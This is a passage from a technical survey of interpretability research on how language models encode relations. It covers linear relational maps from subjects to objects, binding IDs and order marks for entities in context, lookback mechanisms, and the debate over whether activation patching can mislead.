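Researchers in this area often write about "the vector for cat" at layer 16 as if it still belonged to the word "cat". Abdelhalim and colleagues call this the token continuity assumption and reject it. They report that a token's vector becomes substantially less similar to its starting embedding by the middle layers, as attention mixes in information from other positions. A relation between two deep vectors might then hold between mixtures of information from several positions rather than between individual words.

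The mixing is real, but a vector can become less similar to its original embedding and still encode the word. Suppose the layers add a perpendicular vector three times as long as the original embedding. The cosine similarity falls to about 0.32, but a linear map can still recover the original exactly. A better test is whether one can still identify the word from the vector at its position. In Arditi's plots of layer 26 of 32, the vectors still formed groups according to the current word and the one before it. The polar probe's results at layer 16 also depend on each vector retaining something specific to its own word, since the probe has to connect the right pairs.

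How much this matters depends on the claim. Zhang and McCoy use the vector at the full stop for what it contains about the rest of the sentence, so it doesn't need to represent a full stop. A claim that a model links "cat" to "chases" needs more evidence than a regular offset between the two positions. The researcher also has to show that the offset follows the words when they move to other positions, or that changing one of the vectors changes what the model does with that word.

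## Evidence from linear maps between subjects and objects

When a language model recalls a fact, such as that Miles Davis played the trumpet, the text contains the subject (Miles Davis) but not the object (the trumpet), so there is no second token vector to compare with the first. Researchers have instead looked for a function that maps the subject's vector to the vector from which the model predicts the object. If one simple function worked for every musician, it would compactly describe the relation "plays the instrument".

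### Calculating a map from the model's derivatives

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested a linear relational map, which is a matrix plus an offset. Their main model was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021. The map's input is $s$, the vector at the subject's last token in an early or middle layer. Its target is $o$, the final layer's vector at the last position, which the model converts into scores for the next token. For a fixed prompt wording, the model computes $o$ from $s$ through some complicated function $o=F(s)$.

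Hernandez and colleagues don't train the map. They calculate it from the model itself:

1. They choose eight subject–object pairs for one relation, such as eight musicians and their instruments.
2. For each pair, they write a prompt that gives the other seven pairs as examples and ends with the subject and the relation. They run the model and record $s_i$ and $F(s_i)$.
3. They compute the Jacobian $J_i$, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in $o$ changes as one number in $s$ changes.
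4. They use the Jacobian to approximate the model near that subject by $F(s)\approx F(s_i)+J_i(s-s_i)$.
5. They average the eight approximations, which gives

$$A=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}J_i,\qquad b=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(F(s_i)-J_is_i\big).$$

Each Jacobian has millions of entries, so eight of them contain far more information than eight pairs of vectors. This probably explains why the map matched the model better than a linear regression on the same eight examples.

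The result needs one correction. For four relations, Hernandez and colleagues measured how much the output really changes between one subject and another, and it was 2.5 to 4.3 times the change that $A$ predicts. They therefore multiply the matrix by a constant, $\beta$:

$$o\approx\beta As+b.$$

Averaged over all relations, the map gave the same answer as GPT-J 43% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 59% of the time with $\beta=2.25$, the value finally chosen. With $\beta=0$, the map ignores the subject and gives one answer for the whole relation, which still matched GPT-J's answer 17% of the time.

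A map that predicts the model's answers might still have nothing to do with how the model finds them, so they also ran the map backwards. Suppose the aim is to make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. The model already gives that answer for Cat Stevens, whose output vector $o'$ serves as the target. If the map is right, the vector for Miles Davis should change by

$$\Delta s=A^{-1}(o'-o).$$

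An exact inverse works badly because it amplifies noise. If $A$ shrinks vectors in some direction to a thousandth of their length, the inverse stretches any noise in that direction a thousandfold. The edits therefore use an inverse of $A$ along only its strongest directions, between 17 and 243 of them depending on the relation. After one such edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". Across all relations, the edits produced the intended answer 81% of the time.

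### Which relations fit

The test set had 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, covering famous people and places, everyday knowledge, word forms, and stereotypes such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues tested only subjects for which the model gave the right object, and counted a match when the map and the model agreed on the object's first token. For 48% of the relations, they found robust maps, which matched the model more than roughly 60% of the time.

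A fixed offset with no matrix, the simplest of the mathematical proposals, did worse in every category. A map from the subject's initial embedding, instead of its vector in a later layer, also did worse in every category.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on OLMo-3-7B, a 2025 model, and again found that the fit varied enormously between relations.

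| Relation | GPT-J: map matches model | GPT-J: edit succeeds | OLMo-3-7B: map matches model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and its comparative | 98% | 94% | not tested |
| Country and its capital | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Person and instrument | 59% | 76% | 89% |
| City and its country | 44% | 89% | 89% |
| Company and its headquarters | 21% | 49% | 54% |
| Person and father | 7% | 28% | 7% |
| Company and its CEO | 6% | 31% | 5% |

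The OLMo scores are somewhat inflated because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation using the same subjects they used to compute the scores.

Linear maps fail most clearly on the CEO relation. GPT-J could name the CEOs of dozens of companies, but no linear method matched it on more than 6% of them, at any layer. Hernandez and colleagues found that the linear methods did worst mostly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. They suggest that these relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer, and that it uses a more complicated procedure, possibly spread over several layers.

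Where a map does fit, it can detect a fact that the model doesn't output. In one test, the prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J almost always answered "Oslo". The capital map, applied to the vector at the last mention of "England", typically had London among its top three answers. Over 11,891 such prompts for various relations, the maps ranked the true answer first 54% of the time, compared with 2% for the model. The true fact was evidently still available in the subject's vector when the model copied the false one from the prompt.

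### Using one relation's map on another relation

*Linearity of Relation Decoding* treated each relation as having its own map. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, asked how separate the maps really are. The 47 matrices for GPT-J have about 788 million entries in total. Christ and colleagues replaced them with one small network that produces a matrix for any of the relations. In the simpler of their two designs, the matrix for relation $r$ is

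$$A_r=P_o^\top\Big(\sum_k r_kT_k\Big)P_s .$$

The matrix $P_s$ reduces the subject's vector to at most 300 numbers, and $P_o^\top$ expands the result back to full size. All relations share these two matrices and the small matrices $T_k$, and differ only in the weights $r_k$. A tensor product code with few role dimensions has the same form, since its role matrices are also weighted sums of shared blocks.

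Networks with fewer than a million parameters gave the right object more often than the original maps, whose accuracy was 41%. That figure isn't comparable with the 59% above, because Christ and colleagues score a map against the true answer, whereas Hernandez and colleagues score it against the model's own answer and leave out facts the model gets wrong.

They trained the small network on the correct answers instead of shrinking the existing maps, so this is also not compression in the usual sense. Its nearly one million parameters may be enough to memorise many of the training pairs. On unseen pairs from a larger set of 79 relations, the network was right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. So the maps do share structure, but the network's parameter count overstates how simply a network can capture the relations.

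In their second experiment, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. A map that encoded one specific relation should fail on the others, and many did. But the three maps from an occupation, a university degree or a character trait to the gender associated with it worked on each other's subjects, with scores around 65%. The occupation map even did better on character traits than the trait map did. The maps from a landmark, a city or a language to a country were also partly interchangeable, and so were the maps from adjectives and nouns to their antonyms. Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a coarse property, such as "country of X", whatever kind of thing X is.

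The gender scores are weak support for this, because there are only two possible answers and guessing the more common one would be right at least half the time. The country and antonym groups are better evidence. Some groups had a less interesting explanation. The map from a theorem to the mathematician it is named after also worked for computer chips and their manufacturers, apparently because the subject's name contains the answer in both cases. The map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "fast" and "fastest" often begin with the same token. Several relations that the researchers expected to share an "age" property had nothing in common.

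If the property account is right, transfer to new relations should be poor, and it mostly was. The small network could produce a working matrix for an unseen relation only if its training data included a very similar one. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 9", the network reached 96% on additions and subtractions of other amounts. These relations vary along one regular scale, so a new relation lies between ones the network has already learned.

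### What the matrix and the offset each contribute

If a map extracts only "city in this country", the maps for capitals and largest cities should give the same answer. Rohweder and colleagues tested this on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, and for which OLMo-3-7B answers both questions correctly. The capital map gave the capital for 12 of the 22, and the largest-city map gave the largest city for 12. So complete maps distinguish the two relations, at least for about half the countries.

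They then combined the offset from one map with the matrix from another. The capital offset with the largest-city matrix still produced 12 capitals, while the largest-city offset with the capital matrix produced 8 largest cities, down from 12. With a matrix from a prompt about currencies, the two offsets produced 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. The offsets alone produced none. The capital and largest-city matrices are therefore largely interchangeable, the currency matrix is a poorer substitute, and most of the difference between "capital" and "largest city" is in the offset.

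It may seem odd that a constant can do this, since it is the same for every country. But the score for each token $t$, apart from the final normalisation, is

$$\text{score}(t)=\beta\,u_t\cdot As+u_t\cdot b,$$

where $u_t$ is the token's row in the output matrix. The second term could raise the scores of capitals in general, while the first raises the scores of places connected with Australia. Canberra would then win because it benefits from both. If so, Christ and colleagues are right that the matrix extracts a broad property, but the offset can narrow it to one relation. The experiment is small, and its value of $\beta$ came from an earlier run on some of the same countries.

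For word forms, the matrix is almost as accurate without the offset. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) fitted maps to GPT-J for 14 word-form relations, such as the one between a noun and its plural. The full map matched the model 95% of the time, and the matrix without the offset matched it 90%. For other relations, such as facts and word meanings, the figures were 61% and 40%. Adding only an offset to the subject's vector did not reproduce the word forms.

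A likely reason for this difference is that a singular noun almost entirely determines its plural, and the two have nearly the same meaning. In contrast, many things are green, and a typical colour is often a good guess. Xia and Kalita found that in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% on plurals in Llama-7b and the full map scored 68%. On the colours of things, the matrix alone scored 19% and the full map 70%.

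Scoring by the first token could inflate the word-form results, since a map that only copied the subject would be counted as correct whenever both words start with the same token. Xia and Kalita checked examples and found that the matrix usually scored the correct form higher than the bare stem. They did not edit any subject vectors, so their evidence is only about prediction.

### Fitting the model's whole distribution

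The Jacobian method uses only a few examples and compares only the top answer. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on thousands of examples and compared the probabilities of all the possible answers. For example, they asked the model whether a sentence is in the past, present or future tense. They ran the model twice on each sentence, once with the question and once without it. They then trained a probe to predict the model's probabilities in the run with the question, using the vector from the run without it.

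They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$d_{\text{KL}}=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\hat p(y)},$$

where $p$ is the model's distribution over the answers and $\hat p$ is the probe's. It is zero when they are identical. If the model gives "past" a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly, a divergence of 0.02 corresponds to a probe that gives "past" about 83%. A divergence of 0.23 corresponds to about 60%.

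For tense, the divergence on new sentences was about 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.57 and 1.70 for probes trained on shuffled vectors. Part of the gap between the models arises because Gemma's probabilities are more extreme, so errors increase the divergence more. But even relative to the shuffled baselines, Llama's encoding of tense is closer to linear.

A trained probe can learn a task by itself. One way to check for this is to test it on whether a sentence states a fact or an opinion, a task on which Llama did no better than always giving the most common answer. The probe predicted Llama's answers, including wrong ones, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses and false alarms) of 0.88, but it scored 0.63 against the true answers. The probe was evidently tracking Llama's answers and had not learned the distinction independently.

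In Llama, probes could predict answers about tense and language from early layers, while probes for truth and opinion did best in the middle layers. Rewording the question made little difference in Llama but mattered more in Gemma's early layers. Valer and colleagues also report that the Jacobian method missed several relations that their probes found. Their version of the method used five examples per relation and a different prompt, so the gap may be due to the amount of data as much as the method.

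Each of their questions asks about a property of one sentence and has between two and 20 possible answers. Success on these questions is consistent with the idea that linear maps extract properties, but it can't show how a model handles a relation such as "father of", where almost every subject needs a different answer.

### A theory of factual recall

Why should any of this be linear? Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, give one possible reason. They consider a transformer with one layer that must memorise $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, with a randomly chosen attribute for each combination. One way to do this would be to give every subject an arbitrary vector and store all the facts in the weights. In their alternative, the vector for a subject already contains its answers to every question:

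$$x=\big(v_{g_1},\,v_{g_2},\,\dots,\,v_{g_R}\big).$$

Here $g_\ell$ is the subject's attribute under relation $\ell$, and $v_{g_\ell}$ is a code for that attribute whose entries are each $1$ or $-1$. For Miles Davis, one block would be the code for the trumpet and another the code for Alton, where Davis was born. This is a tensor product representation with relations as roles and attributes as fillers.

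Attention brings the subject and the relation together at one position. The MLP then computes, for every block,

$$\max(0,\;v_{g_\ell}-f_\ell)-\max(0,\;-v_{g_\ell}-f_\ell),$$

where $f_\ell$ is zero for the relation in the question and at least two for all the others. When $f_\ell=0$, an entry of $1$ gives $1-0=1$ and an entry of $-1$ gives $0-1=-1$, so the block passes through unchanged. When $f_\ell$ is two or more, both terms are zero and the block disappears. The MLP contains no facts and only selects the block that the question asks for.

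This accounts for linear maps. The gate is nonlinear, but once the relation is fixed, it only copies one block of the subject's vector, which is a linear operation. The Jacobian of such a network would be the matrix that selects that block.

The construction needs $6R\log_2N+1$ dimensions, or 1,153 for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. Networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on this task memorised everything with 128. When the subjects had fixed random vectors, training needed 512 dimensions, because the network had to store the facts in its weights. They also tested the mechanism directly:

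- They changed one attribute in a subject's vector. The network usually changed its answer to the corresponding question and kept its other answers.
- They invented an entirely new set of facts, calculated subject vectors to encode them, and left the rest of the network frozen. The network answered many questions about the new facts correctly with no further training, so its MLP had learned to select attributes in general.
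- They made the vectors too small. With 48 dimensions the network was right 59% of the time, and in 84% of its errors it gave another attribute of the right subject. Chance would produce 0.37%.

The theory also implies that a model can answer a two-step question, such as who the mother of someone's wife is, in one pass only if the subject's vector holds the answers for all $R^2$ pairs of relations or the weights store the individual facts. If the model writes down the wife's name first, it can look up that name's vector and answer the question in two single steps.

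For real language models, the evidence is less direct. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models with up to 14 billion parameters. The probes used a subject's vector to predict the first token of the answer from the whole vocabulary. For new people, the top prediction was correct 58% to 66% of the time at the best layer. On facts from a public dataset built from Wikipedia, the probes scored 53% to 55% in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. They scored about 85% on the languages a person speaks, but only 30% to 40% on places of birth. These results show that many attributes are linearly readable from the subject's vector. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from pretrained models is only correlational, so it doesn't show that a selector like theirs reads the attributes.

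The simplest version of the theory also conflicts with the result of swapping the matrices for capitals and largest cities. If each relation had its own block, the largest-city matrix would retrieve the largest city whichever offset it was paired with. But in OLMo-3-7B, it retrieved capitals just as well when paired with the capital offset. The conflict probably arises because the facts in the theory are random. Real relations overlap, and it makes sense for a model to store a country's cities together.

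### Predicting which relations will be linear

If a linear map works by reading what the subject's vector already contains, it should be possible to predict its success without fitting it. Rohweder and colleagues attempted this with what they call an entity lens, which they adapted from the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading from a vector what a model is disposed to say. They place a subject in the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and compute

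$$\frac1n\sum_i J_i(s-s_i),$$

where the $s_i$ are the vectors of other subjects of the same type and the Jacobians $J_i$ come from the same prompt. Subtracting the $s_i$ removes what the subjects have in common. For Russia, the top words include "vodka" and "Kremlin", which distinguish it from other countries. They then check how high the lens ranks the model's answer to the relation's question.

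Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the typical rank predicted how well a linear map would fit, with a correlation of 0.74. The lens uses no information about the relation, but the score uses the model's answers to questions about it. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linearity depends largely on how strongly the model associates a subject with the answer, and less on the relation itself. Consistent with this, when they let the model write freely about each subject, it mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's father 11% of the time.

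The number of possible answers also affects how well a map fits. A map for the gender of a name only has to choose between two words, so it can succeed even though no name is "known for" its gender. Fathers, mothers and CEOs have hundreds of possible answers, nearly all different, and their maps fit even worse than the lens predicts. Training data probably matters too, since relations whose objects are common in OLMo's training text tended to have better maps, with a correlation of 0.57.

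The correlation of 0.74 is sensitive to the choice of model and prompt. In six other models it ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. For GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, applying the model's output matrix to the subject's vector predicted linearity better than the lens did. Rohweder and colleagues first got a correlation of 0.34 for Qwen3-8B, then raised it to 0.66 by adding one line break to the neutral prompt. The results are still consistent with the general idea that linearity depends on how visible the answer already is in the subject's vector, since the output matrix also measures this.

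Flaws in the test set affect all the studies that use it. In the relation between people and their universities, the model's answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people because only the first token counts. Two relations about the years when presidents were born and elected initially had perfect scores because the model and the map both produced a space. With those scores included, the main correlation would have been 0.42. Some subjects can also be mistaken for other people. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gave words that fit a rabbi named Henry Sobel. A poor fit can therefore come from a flawed test question as well as from a nonlinear encoding.

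### How much of the computation a good fit explains

Any smooth function is nearly linear close to one point. A good linear relational map is informative because its matrix and offset also work for subjects that weren't used to calculate them. For the capital of a country, this means that once the vector at "France" has passed through the first few layers, the remaining layers act on it much like a fixed linear map that is the same for other countries.

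The harder part of recall happens earlier. Maps from the initial embeddings fit poorly, and probes for people's attributes also did much worse on the first vectors than on later ones. Between the first vectors and the later ones, the model adds the information that Miles Davis played the trumpet to the vector for his name, and a map that starts after this step can't explain how. The map also doesn't show which attention heads and MLPs carry the information from the subject to the end of the prompt. Two relations with equally good maps could use entirely different components.

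The edits succeeded 81% of the time, which shows that the directions in the map affect the model's answer. They don't show that the map isolates one relation, because an edit counted as a success if the model gave the target answer to one question. An edit that made the model treat Miles Davis as Cat Stevens in every respect would also have counted. To show isolation, an experimenter would have to change the instrument the model gives for Miles Davis and check that the birthplace it gives stays the same. Ravfogel and colleagues did an equivalent test in their small networks, but Hernandez and colleagues did not report one for GPT-J.

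The description "one fixed map turns countries into capitals" is short, and anyone can check its predictions. But people cannot read the matrix itself, and the cross-relation tests show that its name can be misleading, since a matrix fitted to capitals may be closer to "cities of this country". The description also holds only for particular prompt templates and for facts that the model stored in training. Studying links stated only in the prompt, such as the one between Ann and pie, requires experiments that change those links.

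## Interventions on texts with a few linked pairs

Researchers use activation patching to change a link that is stated only in the prompt. They replace some of the prompt's token vectors with vectors from another text and check whether the model's answer changes as a proposed encoding predicts.

### A patching experiment step by step

An experimenter might run the model on two texts, "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and "Sue loves tea, Tom loves rice", and save the vectors at every position and layer. The experimenter replaces the first text's vectors at "pie" with the second text's vectors at "tea" and leaves the rest unchanged. The model then processes the question "Who loves tea?" using the edited vectors in place of the first text's original ones.

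Different codes predict different answers:

- The model may copy each name into the vector of the food. The vectors at "tea" then contain "Sue", so the model should answer "Sue", although the first text doesn't mention that name.
- The model may give both members of an entity group matching marks, and use the same marks in every text. Then "tea" carries the mark of a first group, as "Pete" does, so the model should answer "Pete".
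- The model may link items by where their vectors are. The vectors for "tea" now come just after "Ann", so the model should answer "Ann".

"Pete" would be the most striking result, because neither text links Pete with tea.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt ran experiments of this kind in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), mainly on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model should answer "Bangkok" when asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model attaches an abstract binding ID to each person and country, and answers by finding the country whose ID matches that of the person in the question.

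If this is right, the vectors at "Thailand" contain the country and its ID, and nothing else that affects the answer. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. To test it, they replaced the vectors at one country with those from the same position in another text, and held all the other vectors fixed so that the change could not spread. When they asked about the person paired with the original country, the model gave the capital of the new country. If the new country's vectors had relied on a copy of the name from the other text, the model should not have linked that country to the original person.

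Their second prediction, position independence, was that the link should survive if the vectors move. With rotary embeddings, an experimenter can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. Swapping the positions of the two names made almost no difference to the answers. Swapping the positions of the countries slightly raised the probability of the later country, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it in their scores. That seems reasonable, because a general preference for later countries can't record who lives where.

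Next they asked what form the ID takes. The simplest possibility is that the model adds a vector for the ID to the vector for the item:

$$z_{\text{name}}=f(\text{name})+b_k,\qquad z_{\text{country}}=g(\text{country})+c_k .$$

Here $k$ is the index of the entity group. The vectors $b_k$ and $c_k$ don't have to be equal, as long as later layers can match them. An experimenter can't observe $c_k$ directly but can estimate the difference $c_2-c_1$ by subtracting the average vector for first countries from the average for second countries. Over 500 texts, the contributions of individual countries largely cancel out. Adding this difference to the first country's vectors and subtracting it from the second's should exchange their IDs.

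| Accuracy according to the original text | No change | Countries' IDs exchanged | Names' IDs exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the first person | 99% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Question about the second person | 100% | 3% | 1% | 99% |

The score compares only the two cities that the text implies, so if the edit had only disrupted the model, the score would be about 50%. A score near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. The results in the last column are also hard to explain as damage, because a second edit restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

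The model can also reason with the edited links. In a harder task for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prompt also included the fact that the person living in Paris likes tan, and the question was which colour Elizabeth likes. To answer, the model first had to infer that Elizabeth lives in Paris. Its accuracy was 73% to 79% without any exchange of IDs. Exchanging either set of IDs reduced this to 24% to 28%, and exchanging both restored it to 71% to 77%.

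A model can use binding IDs outside a fixed list. Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between two groups' IDs, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added various combinations of known ID vectors. The model could answer again if the new vectors were far enough apart, even when they matched none of the original IDs, but it confused the two groups if the vectors were close together. Vectors in random directions didn't work, so the model seems to reserve a particular subspace for binding IDs.

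Some of the marks transfer between tasks. In texts about three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the IDs with differences estimated from the same task or from another. Accuracy was 88% with differences from the same task, 87% with those from texts that list all the names before all the countries, 80% with those from texts about who likes which fruit, and 71% with those from texts about coloured shapes. Chance was 33%. The result for separate lists shows that the marks don't depend on the name and the country being in the same clause. Differences from short biographies reached only 47%, perhaps because each biography is about a sentence long and has no single token to carry the mark.

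Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which the model uses a different code. They gave Tulu-13b, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, a film review to classify, with the options listed before the review. One version listed "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and the other swapped the letters. Copying the vectors at the end of each option word and at the space after it from one version to the other almost completely reversed the model's choice of letter. Those tokens are identical in the two versions, so their vectors must have contained the letter itself. In the Pete and Ann experiment, a code like this would produce the answer "Sue". A single model may therefore bind items in more than one way.

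### Marks for the order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the marks contain a property a person can easily understand, the order of mention in the text. The prompts listed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended by asking what one of the boxes contains. The researchers collected the vectors at the box's letter in the question and computed the directions in which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7b, the boxes lined up along one direction in order of mention.

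They then moved vectors along that direction. For a question about the first box, they used

$$x'=x+\alpha B^\top(Bx+\beta v),$$

where $B$ reads the vector's coordinates in the subspace, $v$ is the size of a step, $\beta$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", the second object, and two steps changed it to "map", the third. The match wasn't exact. In this example, three steps still gave "map" and four gave "string", skipping the coat. Dai and colleagues explain this by the fact that each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so a fixed step can stay within a range or jump over one.

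With the scale of 3 that they used for Llama-2-7b, the formula also quadruples what the vector already contained along the order direction, which may push it beyond the values that ordinary text produces. But they saw a similar pattern when they instead added the average difference between boxes in two places, so the result doesn't depend on that formula.

Order of mention is easy to confuse with token position, since the third box is also further into the text than the second. To separate them, Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of various lengths before the list, which moved every box to a later position without changing the order. The value along the direction remained strongly correlated with order and had almost no correlation with filler length. In another test, they compared boxes at the same token position but in different places in the order, and the boxes were still arranged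 along the direction by order.

If the model computes the order while it processes the text and stores that order in the vectors, this result is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position doesn't matter. A vector would then keep its mark for "second" when an experimenter moves it to another position. Order marks would also explain why binding IDs transfer between tasks, because a second fruit and a second country have the same place in their lists.

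The direction doesn't encode whether two items are related. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that objects and boxes were only scattered around, the vectors encoded their order almost as clearly. A shared place in the order can therefore bind two items only if something else has established that they belong together. These experiments also edited only the question, so they show that the model uses an order mark to find the answer, but not how it attached the marks to the objects.

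### Pointers, addresses and retrieved content

Dai and colleagues took their box texts partly from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), by Prakash and others, which compared a language model with versions fine-tuned on tasks such as mathematics. The fine-tuned versions tracked entities better but used mostly the same circuit as the original model. The circuit tracked the position of the correct entity, and the gain came mainly from better handling of this information. The original model's circuit performed better inside the fine-tuned versions than the whole original model did.

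Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed the marks from the story to the answer. Their stories link items in groups of three, each made up of a character, a container and a drink. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must then answer a question such as what Carla believes the cup contains. If the character couldn't know, the correct answer is "unknown".

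Prakash and colleagues explain this with a mechanism they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a mark. It stores one copy, the address, at an earlier token alongside content that may be useful later, and moves the other, the pointer, to the token where the content is needed. An attention head at the later token matches the pointer to the address and copies the content to that token. They suggest that this suits a model that processes a story before the question, because the model can store the content with an address and retrieve it only if a question requires it.

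For the question about Carla's cup, the model uses two lookbacks:

1. The vector at "coffee" holds copies of the order marks for Carla and the cup, which are both "second". These are the address. The question provides matching pointers, and the model retrieves the order mark of the drink, also "second".
2. The mark for "second drink" now becomes a pointer itself. The model matches it to the same mark at "coffee" and retrieves the word.

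The first lookback finds which drink is the answer, and the second finds its name. Prakash and colleagues tested the two steps on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, using 80 pairs of stories for each test. In the most revealing test, the second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so Carla's cup now came first and contained tea. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of this story's prompt into the run on the original story.

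If that vector already contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only a pointer to the first drink, the model should follow the pointer in the original story and output "beer", which answers neither question correctly. Patching in layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases, so the model must replace the pointer with the word between layers 52 and 56. The results were similar when Prakash and colleagues patched only a small subspace instead of the whole vector.

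To test the address, the researchers used a second story with the same words but the two main sentences in reverse order. They swapped the vectors at each drink for those at the same drink in the other story, so the word stayed the same and only the order marks changed. The model then answered with the other drink, most reliably when the swap was made in layers 33 to 38.

Another experiment tested whether the model keeps two copies of each mark, one in the address and one in the pointer. If it does, changing the marks at the characters and containers should have no effect when the change reaches both copies, because they will still match. The answer should change only if the experimenter freezes the vectors at the drinks, which keeps the old address in place. This happened in layers 20 to 34. If there were only one copy, it would be hard to explain why the edit works only when those vectors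 are frozen.

Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Prakash and colleagues think the model then creates another mark at this sentence and uses it to retrieve information about Carla. Patching only the sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In between, they had to patch both, as expected if the sentence holds an address and the later tokens hold a pointer. They couldn't determine exactly what the model retrieves, but suspect it is the order mark for Carla.

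Whole-vector patching gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All these models answer such questions well. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right 95% of the time when the story didn't say who could see whom and 92% when it did, compared with 72% and 31% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the patching experiments used stories for which the model had answered correctly, so they can't show what happens when it fails. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also used the two basic lookbacks for stories with three characters, but none of the three models could reliably answer questions about three characters when some of them could see each other.

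Prakash and colleagues ran some of the tests on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. The pointer appeared in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, much as before. The pointer seemed to have the same meaning, but it occupied a substantially different subspace. Someone who wants to read these marks in ordinary text may therefore have to find the right subspaces again for each kind of text.

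### What a successful patch proves

When patching one direction changes the answer as predicted, it is tempting to conclude that the model uses that direction to store the information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this doesn't follow. Patching input $B$ with information from input $A$ along a direction $v$ of length one gives

$$x_B'=x_B+(v\cdot x_A-v\cdot x_B)\,v .$$

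A small network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x,0,x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always $x$, because the second value is zero for every input and the first has no effect. We can patch the network when its input is 1 by replacing the component of its hidden values along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ with the component from an input of 5. The patch leaves the third value unchanged, but the hidden values go from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$.

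The patch gets this seemingly perfect result by a route that the network never uses on its own. Only the first value differs between the inputs, and it can't affect the output. Patching along a mixture of the two values uses that difference to switch on the second, which can affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In the task where John gives someone a drink at the shop, the model answers "Mary" by using information about which name came first. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction whose exchange best produces the desired change in the output. They applied it to the neurons of one MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and to the residual stream after the same layer.

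| What they exchanged | Reduction in preference for "Mary" | Answers that changed to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP's neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
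| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred "John" on average. In the MLP, the effect depended mostly on a part of the direction that isn't passed to the rest of the model, and it disappeared when they exchanged all the neurons. Neither was true in the residual stream. They even found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones, which makes it unlikely that training had put the information there. They recommend patching the residual stream, because everything a model computes at a position has to pass through it. They also recommend checking a direction by more than its effect on the output.

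In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, objected to the word "illusion" and argued that the test for it would also reject good explanations. In the small network, the third hidden value carries the signal, so its direction is $(0,0,1)$. Part of this direction also has no effect on the output, because a change in the third value can cancel a change in the second. Removing that part leaves $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. When they patched 1 with 5 using this shorter vector, the output was only 1.8, so the test would reject the direction the network uses.

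The example in this calculation is too small to settle the question for either side. The definition of a patch requires a vector of length one, and if one rescales $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$ to that length, the output is 5 and the third value passes the test. But the misleading direction passes too. With a single output, only one direction can remain once the ineffective part is removed, so the test can't be used to distinguish between any two directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden space would make the misleading direction look like the natural one.

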